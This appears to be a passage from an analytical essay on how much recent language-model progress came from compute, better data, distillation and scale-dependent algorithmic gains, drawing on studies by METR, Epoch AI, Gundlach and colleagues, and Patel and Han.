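The ratios above include any growth in actual training compute, so the efficiency gain is the ratio divided by that growth. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra with ten times as many operations as GPT-4, the 37-fold ratio implies a 3.7-fold efficiency gain, and the tenfold ratio implies none. If OpenAI used the same compute for both models, the efficiency gain is the full 37-fold or tenfold.

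The same division can reveal an efficiency gain even when the loss hasn't changed. If the base model behind GPT-5.2 matched GPT-4 with a tenth of the operations, OpenAI made a tenfold gain during the plateau and used it to make a cheaper model. The published record would still look as it does now. This is why the AI educator Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

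Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Kaplan repeats the point and argues that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capabilities. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

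An upper limit on the new models' compute implies a minimum efficiency gain only if we know how much compute the old models used, and Anthropic hasn't said. The size of the gain also depends on which compute is counted. Kaplan says that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write) and reinforcement learning all use it. If a company uses a lot of compute to make better data, its final training run will be very efficient, but the whole process may be less efficient than that run suggests. Even so, the disclosure makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's recent progress came mainly from bigger training runs, and it is better evidence for large efficiency gains than either loss curve.

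### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

Steady growth in effective compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly. On the illustrative curve with a floor of 0.4, one tenfold increase lowers the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, and the next lowers it only to 0.66. OpenAI's loss instead fell faster after February 2026. METR's slopes correspond to effective compute growing 1.3- or 1.6-fold a year before that date and 12- or 45-fold a year afterwards, depending on which of the two curves is used. A forecaster needs to know whether the faster growth will last.

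The most mundane explanation, proposed by gw, is that OpenAI put a two-year backlog of research to use together with a lot of unused hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The bend in METR's plot is also around March. gw also calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining over the previous two years. GPT-4.5's reception fits that account. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the release was widely seen as disappointing, at a time when companies were reportedly no longer getting enough out of larger pretraining runs.

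The timing also allows for this. gw infers a gap of five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. By outside estimates, the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up in a few overlapping steps. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

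Anthropic's record gives gw's account some support. If a new source of discoveries had sped up the whole industry, both companies' loss curves should bend about equally, whereas a backlog builds up only at a company that has stalled. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that METR thinks part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat years, during which Anthropic's loss kept falling.

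If there was a backlog, forecasters would do better to extend the average slope over the plateau and the descent together than either of METR's slopes. On the illustrative curves, effective compute grew 1.9- or 2.7-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, including any growth in hardware. Both rates are lower than the threefold a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to better methods alone, and the roughly 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Different exponents could close the gap, as could OpenAI having made its models cheaper instead of better during the plateau. But on this reading, the steep part of the curve gives no reason to raise the public estimates.

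A second possibility is that researchers started finding improvements faster because AI was helping them. This would matter far more for takeoff, since a self-reinforcing process need not run out as a backlog does. The direct evidence is weak and comes from a different company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated this speedup and thought AI was probably a main cause, but cited no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. At OpenAI, Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. He wrote this after the steep fall, which suggests that he doesn't regard the fall as the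 avalanche.

The bend may also not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data, and mentions a separate worry about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, each prediction is harder, and the loss per token rises even for an equally good model. Without a correction, the record would then understate progress between those two models, and part of the plateau would be an illusion. The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026, although a later switch could also have affected the record.

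Ord also objects to the use of code, because newer models train on more of it and may have become better at predicting code in particular. Patel and Han had trained their own models on different data, so for a similar reason they avoided comparing them by loss on a fixed text. The best reply comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov measured the losses of models that anyone can download on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only material from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. That makes it less likely that code gives a badly distorted picture, though it can't rule out a distortion at OpenAI, whose test text is its own code.

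OpenAI could settle most of this with data it already has. The training compute for each of the 13 models would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs. Losses on several kinds of recent text, calculated per character to remove the effect of the tokenizer, would show whether any of the fall was a measurement artefact. Determining whether OpenAI was using up a backlog of improvements or discovering them faster would require knowing when researchers found each one, not when the company first used it in a major run. OpenAI could also train small models with its 2024, 2025 and 2026 methods on equal compute, which would measure the gains directly, at least at that scale.

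Failing that, outsiders can wait to see how fast the figure for OpenAI's released models falls. If the 2026 slope holds, it will fall from 0.76 to 0.70 by about April 2027. At the earlier slope, that would take until the second half of 2029. A backlog should run out somewhere in between.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Even a perfect record of pretraining loss would miss much of the improvement in models' capabilities. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, at 0.902 to 0.904. But on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three but scores 137, less than either reasoning model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a loss of 0.279 but score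 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning and, in a passage Faisal quotes, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

When OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break in trend. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a hypothesis to explain this in a short research note that Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for instance by reasoning through many steps before answering. Progress on either raises benchmark scores. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time, so capability could have grown at a steady pace while its source changed. If the researchers are right, the sevenfold acceleration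 in loss mostly reflects a change in where the progress came from, and a takeoff forecast that treats it as a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress will be badly wrong.

Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improve in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) would remain if pretraining loss stopped improving.

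The fit is good for such a small sample, and the result barely changes with the kind of text. Restricting the data to a single laboratory changes the estimate more, but it stays within the error bars. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models at the frontier. Even so, the open-weight figure is large enough that an efficiency estimate based only on loss, such as the threefold a year from models up to 2023, could leave out about half of recent progress. Adding the missing half back as efficiency would be a mistake, because the date coefficient reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including bigger budgets for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which also use compute.

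## How much came from better data and from imitating stronger models

The second premise is that past gains came from the kind of discoveries that researchers can keep making. Forecasters usually call any improvement that added compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". The term suggests new ideas about how to train models, but it also covers compute saved by training on better text or by copying a stronger model, and it isn't obvious that either can go on for long.

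In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, proposed training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, using the same compute each time, to see whether the new recipe or the new data helps more. He expected it to be the data. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in September 2026, and their results support his prediction.

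### Old and new recipes on old and new data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), the starting values and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

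Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate an efficiency gain, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or dataset matched the score the older one reached with a given budget.

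| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain at 10^19 FLOP | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The separate gains multiply to 44, but changing both together gave a gain of only about 15. A developer who already had the 2025 data would therefore have gained little from the 2025 recipe at this scale. One possible reason is that a model with better data reaches the target score on less than a tenth of the budget, and modern recipes may help less at smaller budgets. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual components from modern models and similarly found that combined improvements can yield less than the product of their separate effects (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

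The compute savings from improving the recipe and improving the dataset don't multiply in this case, although Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They base that description on benchmark scores, where a fixed contribution from each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation, but independence in benchmark points does not guarantee that compute savings multiply.

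The largest of these training runs used 10^19 FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is ten million times as much. Patel and Han could test only public recipes, and they gave every model the same tokenizer and a short context (the amount of text it can process at once), which excludes several kinds of progress. They also used no synthetic data or material written by paid experts. They tuned the recipes only lightly, so they expect the true uncertainty about the 3.7 figure to be larger than their error bars.

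How well a dataset does also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that little of what a model learns from such material helps on OLMES, which consists mainly of questions in ordinary English. The datasets could have ranked differently on a coding benchmark.

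### Filtering and rewriting

Training on a token takes the same compute whether it comes from a textbook or from spam, so a developer with limited compute gets better results by leaving out the spam. This advantage may shrink as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. Once models had at least 330 million parameters and had gone through the text enough times, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five filtered versions. Large models also learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

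These results fit Patel and Han's suspicion that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for mediocre text. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on one standard filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times the 10^26 mentioned above. Developers may do better with looser filters long before that, so the 12-fold gain from data is probably smaller at the frontier, but not zero.

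The choice of data still clearly mattered in one set of much larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Nvidia, which trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Each run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, some 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. The average score on ten benchmarks was 53.2, 57.0 or 60.1, depending on the dataset. That seven-point spread is larger than the improvement from the new architectural component that the paper tests, but it can't be converted into a compute saving without knowing how the scores rise with compute.

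The best of the three datasets contains web text that a language model had rewritten, a form of synthetic data that can save a lot of compute. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on model-written textbooks alone was worse.

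That result also counts against Byrnes's expectation that better data would improve benchmark scores but not perplexity, because Kang and colleagues measured loss on a fixed set of texts. But their baseline was unfiltered web text, so a good filter might have achieved part of the same saving.

Producing the text also takes compute. The team used a 7-billion-parameter model, which needs roughly 14 billion operations to write one token. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a token takes about 6 billion. If the larger model writes a third of the training tokens, the total compute for the run rises by nearly 80%, which reduces a tenfold saving to less than sixfold. The extra compute matters much less if the model being trained is large or the developer reuses the text.

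Rewriting web pages as training data doesn't require a strong model. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical word problems. Training on any of the four formats gave better results than training on the best ordinary web dataset they tested. Word problems from a model with 1 billion parameters gave an average score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for those from a 27-billion-parameter model and 13.8 for the web dataset. Even a 6.2-billion-parameter model learned about as much from the text of the smallest adequate model as from that of the largest. A frontier developer could therefore use this method without waiting for a stronger model.

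### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, by contrast, needs a stronger model. A "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that came next in the text. After "she poured the coffee into the", the text might continue with "cup", but the teacher also gives a high probability to "mug", so the student learns from one example that both words fit. Many companies can't see the probabilities from a competitor's model, so they train on its written answers instead, which people also call distillation.

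Training a small model to imitate a stronger one can save a lot of compute if the stronger model already exists. Epoch AI's essay on software progress cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That is a 33-fold saving for a developer who already has the teacher. A developer starting without it would have to train both models, which takes 103% of the compute needed to train the teacher alone.

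*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers with up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation works better only if the teacher already exists or will be used for more than one student, and only up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. With enough data or compute, distillation never reached a lower loss than ordinary training.

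A student can outperform its teacher, and some students in these experiments ended up with a lower loss than their teachers. Stronger teachers sometimes produced worse students, because the students could no longer imitate them. Distillation doesn't advance the frontier by itself because of the compute needed to train the teacher. The developer of the world's best model has no better one to imitate. It can train an even larger model as a teacher and sell only the student, but the larger model is then the frontier, and its compute belongs in the total. An outsider who counts only the student's training run will see a big efficiency gain that nobody could have made without the teacher.

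Companies behind the frontier do gain from imitating stronger models, but the size of the gain is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1, in which it trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. Distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on a test of graduate-level science and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on that mathematics test but only 29% on a harder one, where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

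Most of the real examples come from Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs for training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). If followers rely on these outputs, their efficiency depends partly on the leader's progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore ask how large the gap between the two countries would be if American companies slowed down, rather than how large it is now (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, 2026).

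Millidge thinks people exaggerate the effect of copying stronger models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he writes that copied answers mostly give a model a useful start, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without that start, and it worked, though it was less efficient and a little odd. He adds that Western companies get a similar start by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies copy models mainly because it is cheaper.

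### What is left for the learning algorithms

Millidge argues more broadly that "algorithmic progress" should be split into algorithms and data, and that data accounts for most of it. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test models on.

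Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. Someone who has prepared for a certain kind of exam all their life will do well on it without having more innate ability. He suspects that Llama 2 still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the other model does. He admits that his evidence is mostly experience. The comparison of the two models doesn't isolate data quality, because training on more data also takes more compute.

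Byrnes reaches a similar view by splitting progress into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer | Under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and one correction |
| Longer context | Cheaper ways to store earlier text | Very important, but no figure |
| Fitting the code to the hardware | Faster attention code, less precise numbers | 20× over a hasty first version, perhaps 3× later on, with a ceiling |
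| Data | Expert answers, synthetic text, distillation | Important, but no figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

DeepMind corrected this in 2022, when it showed with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Apart from that and the transformer, Byrnes counts a two- to threefold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. He counts less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and allows another twofold for tricks they didn't cover. These gains multiply to about ninefold, or roughly 30% a year.

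This is far below Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Some commenters objected that Amodei was describing only the current rate. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, doubts that the rate was much lower before.

One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued, in a reply written mostly by Claude, that the experiments behind this estimate missed most of the field's work because they tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than forty. The reader listed many that appear in DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

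Some techniques change the architecture. DeepSeek-V3 divides part of the model into 256 small "experts" and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. Kimi K2 has 384 experts. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses the model's working memory of earlier text. Other techniques change training, such as having the model predict several tokens ahead, or using a version of the Muon optimizer that prevented loss spikes during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. There are also post-training methods, such as a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need the usual second model to estimate how well an answer will do.

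The reply shows that Byrnes's estimate rests on a small sample, but not how much the missing innovations add. Muon is the only one on the list with its own figure, about twofold. If ten others each raised efficiency by 20%, their combined gain would be about sixfold; at 2% each, it would be only about 1.2-fold. Two entries, rewriting text and training models to fill in missing passages, are arguably improvements to data. One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that their study stopped in mid-2023 and that they consider several later innovations important. Byrnes first guessed a three- to fivefold gain from the core algorithms, then raised his guess to tenfold after such comments.

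The same exchange includes a tenfold gain that nobody can confidently explain. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The reader took this as evidence for better algorithms. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training set had about twenty times as much text from books, and a lot of news. Unpublished tricks could also explain the gap. Either way, the older model was more efficient, so the gap did not come from steady progress in the field's public methods.

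Data is unlikely to explain all of the progress. Ho points out that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Those exclusions don't remove the effect of better data filtering, but they make it hard to attribute the whole trend to imitation.

### Can gains from data continue?

A better dataset mainly helps with the subjects it covers, unlike a better optimizer, which should help with almost any text. A takeoff forecast depends on models getting better at AI research, and far less text shows how a good researcher chooses experiments than how to write code. A tenfold gain on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of a tenfold gain on research.

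Producing data also takes money and labour. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, and thought it plausible that developers' spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year. At that pace, $2 billion would become roughly $300 billion in four years. If efficiency has grown partly because developers spent more on data, a forecaster who extends the trend also assumes that this spending will keep growing, or that AI will take over the experts' work.

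The supply of good text also limits progress. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl, and more careful selection can yield only limited gains. If data stopped improving and recipes alone kept improving 1.24-fold a year, a tenfold gain would take nearly 11 years instead of about five.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a related limit, which it calls the human-quality ceiling. So far, developers have mostly improved data by finding or buying work closer to that of the best human experts. Once data reaches that level, developers can't collect anything better, so AI has to produce it. Forecasts that extend today's rate of improvement could therefore be too aggressive.

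But AI can make data, and some of the methods already work. A small model can rewrite text for a larger one, and reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own successful attempts. A model can also think for a long time about a problem and then train on the result. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many past improvements to data look like things that automated researchers could find by trying out datasets and measuring the results. Even if each dataset is a one-time discovery, this kind of search can be repeated. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes much of the daily work of improving models as working out how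 to capture and scale up synthetic data.

Forethought expects the human-quality ceiling to slow a software intelligence explosion once, but not to stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled its length. Data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small. But AI most clearly produces its own good data where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program. People often can't tell whether a research idea was worth pursuing until someone has run the experiment, so data about research judgement will take compute to produce.

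## Gains that appear only at large scale

Patel and Han measured a 3.7-fold gain from six years of new training recipes, using small training runs. A frontier developer might save far more compute with the same recipes, because some methods help more as training runs get bigger. If most past gains are like this, part of what outsiders have measured as better algorithms came from buying more chips. The measured rates would then reflect few discoveries, and efficiency would improve much more slowly once compute stopped growing.

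The main evidence is an MIT study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries produced the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had calculated. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale but a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, mostly because of two changes that help more as compute grows.

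### How a steeper curve produces a growing gain

One of the two changes is the switch to transformers in 2017. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. A transformer processes all the tokens at once and calculates how each relates to the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers.

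With those exponents, ten times the compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of a transformer's. As compute increases, an LSTM therefore needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. That multiple is 7.9 for a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, 29 at roughly 3 × 10^16 and, by extrapolation, 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The gain grows almost tenfold across these comparisons, although neither method changes.

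The fitted lines cross at around 10^13 FLOP when extrapolated to smaller amounts of compute, and below that point the LSTM would do better. A researcher who only had enough compute for experiments below that point could have rejected the transformer.

The other change is in how a developer splits compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that size and data should grow about equally. With 10^23 FLOP, the old rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the new one gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

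The two rules nearly agree at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues tested theirs, but they diverge in larger runs. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the split raises efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 7-fold at 10^23 and over 40-fold at 10^25. These figures assume that developers followed the old rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that nobody knows which developers did. A developer can also correct the split only once, so this kind of gain can't be repeated.

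### Small changes that combine to less than their product

To measure smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component and retrained the model. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
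| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

The researchers then undid four changes at once to get something close to a 2017 transformer. Based on the gains measured separately, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

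Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparison with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern AI model can reduce performance by more than the newer component originally improved it, so this kind of test overstates what each invention contributed.

The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. When the researchers used individual training runs instead of fitted lines, the four changes together gave a 2.7-fold gain, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The figure for the path from the LSTM dropped to 5.9. Both methods give less than the product, but the ablations don't establish how much less.

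The shortfall matters for anyone who estimates a tenfold gain by multiplying small ones. Thirteen improvements of 20% multiply to about tenfold, but they would give only about fivefold if they fell short by the same proportion, on a log scale, as the path from the LSTM did. A company can avoid this mistake by testing each new method on top of everything it already uses, since gains measured in sequence multiply to the total. The risk is greatest for outsiders who collect figures from separate papers, each with its own baseline.

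Gundlach and colleagues multiply the measured 7.9-fold gain by estimates from other research: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. The product is about 76, which leaves a 290-fold gap to 22,000.

### From 76-fold to 3,360-fold

The researchers close most of that gap by extending their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023.

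| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule for splitting compute | 352× | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share has to be calculated from logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88%. A factor of 6.5 in the 22,000 remains unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations they didn't test, or errors in their exponents.

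People also quote a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from this research. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which extrapolated to 2025. It should not be confused with the 22,000-fold figure, which covers a different period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version to show how much the gain depends on growing compute budgets. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of this smaller gain comes from the switch to transformers.

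The main objection is that the results are extrapolated too far. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and used roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho objects that the paper's earlier version inferred gains at 10^23 FLOP from LSTM runs below 10^17. The revised version stops at about 10^22, which is still five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Ho adds that a difference in slope between tiny models might not persist in large ones.

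A small error in the slopes would greatly change the result. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate, but also much smaller totals. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale throughout, so the claim about their share is more robust than the 3,360-fold figure.

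Poor tuning of the LSTMs could also exaggerate the difference. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few people have tried to scale LSTMs to modern budgets. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both, and chose single-layer LSTMs because two-layer ones did worse at every size. They acknowledge that better settings might still narrow the gap. Earlier research is mixed. A study of speech models found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found little difference between architectures.

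The researchers may have misclassified some of the other changes as scale-independent. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and they treat the two as equal. If the difference is real, it would double the gain from the newer components over seven orders of magnitude of compute. The twofold figure for mixture of experts may also be too low. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Within each study, the gain grows with compute.

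Scale dependence is a weaker explanation for the most recent progress, because it requires training compute to grow. In February 2026 Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that growth in compute was limited.

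### A rate that depends on the starting point

Scale-dependent gains also make a yearly rate of progress ambiguous, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, in line with the historical growth of about 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they are twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every compute budget, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

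Both rates describe the same models. The first is high because the LSTM falls further behind the transformer as training compute grows, but developers today would rarely choose an LSTM. A developer who already uses transformers benefits from their steeper curve just by scaling up, and the transformer scaling law already includes that benefit. A forecaster who adds a 63% yearly efficiency gain to that scaling law counts the same improvement twice.

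This problem could affect some public estimates more than others. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an equation to language models from before and after the switch to transformers, and it attributes improvement to the passage of time. As budgets grew, the transformer's widening lead could therefore look like a steady supply of new methods. They separately estimated the transformer's contribution as a single factor, 9.6-fold, for all scales. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition doesn't have this problem, because they used a fixed target and the training runs they compared got smaller over time.

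For a forecast that holds compute fixed, the more useful figure is how much transformers have improved since 2017 at a given scale. The 2.6-fold gain from everything else, spread over six years, is about 17% a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes more than 14 years. Including the uncertain figures for data and tokenizers raises the total to about 12-fold, or 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain then takes between five and six years. Patel and Han measured about 15-fold over a different six years with budgets of 10^19 FLOP. It is encouraging that the 12-fold and 15-fold figures are close, though both leave out post-training and whatever companies have kept secret.

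### Sorting advances by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already proposed in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the largest gains depend on scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little or even harm at low compute. They regard the boundary as gradual. The label refers to the scale at which an advance helps, which may be far above the scale at which somebody first thought of it.

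Their compute-dependent group includes the transformer (an estimated 20- to 50-fold gain), mixture of experts (about 7-fold) and sparse attention (4.8- to 7-fold). Sparse attention saves work on long texts by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent group includes layer normalization (which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size), rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation). Those three together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold in the team's own experiments.

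The two sets of numbers come from different kinds of evidence. The team calculated the large gains from results in other people's papers. For the transformer, they used compute figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller version used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to beat the best earlier system for translating English into German, which used 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold saving. The 50-fold figure comes from a larger transformer that translated English into French. Both comparisons are with an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, so they probably overstate the transformer's savings.

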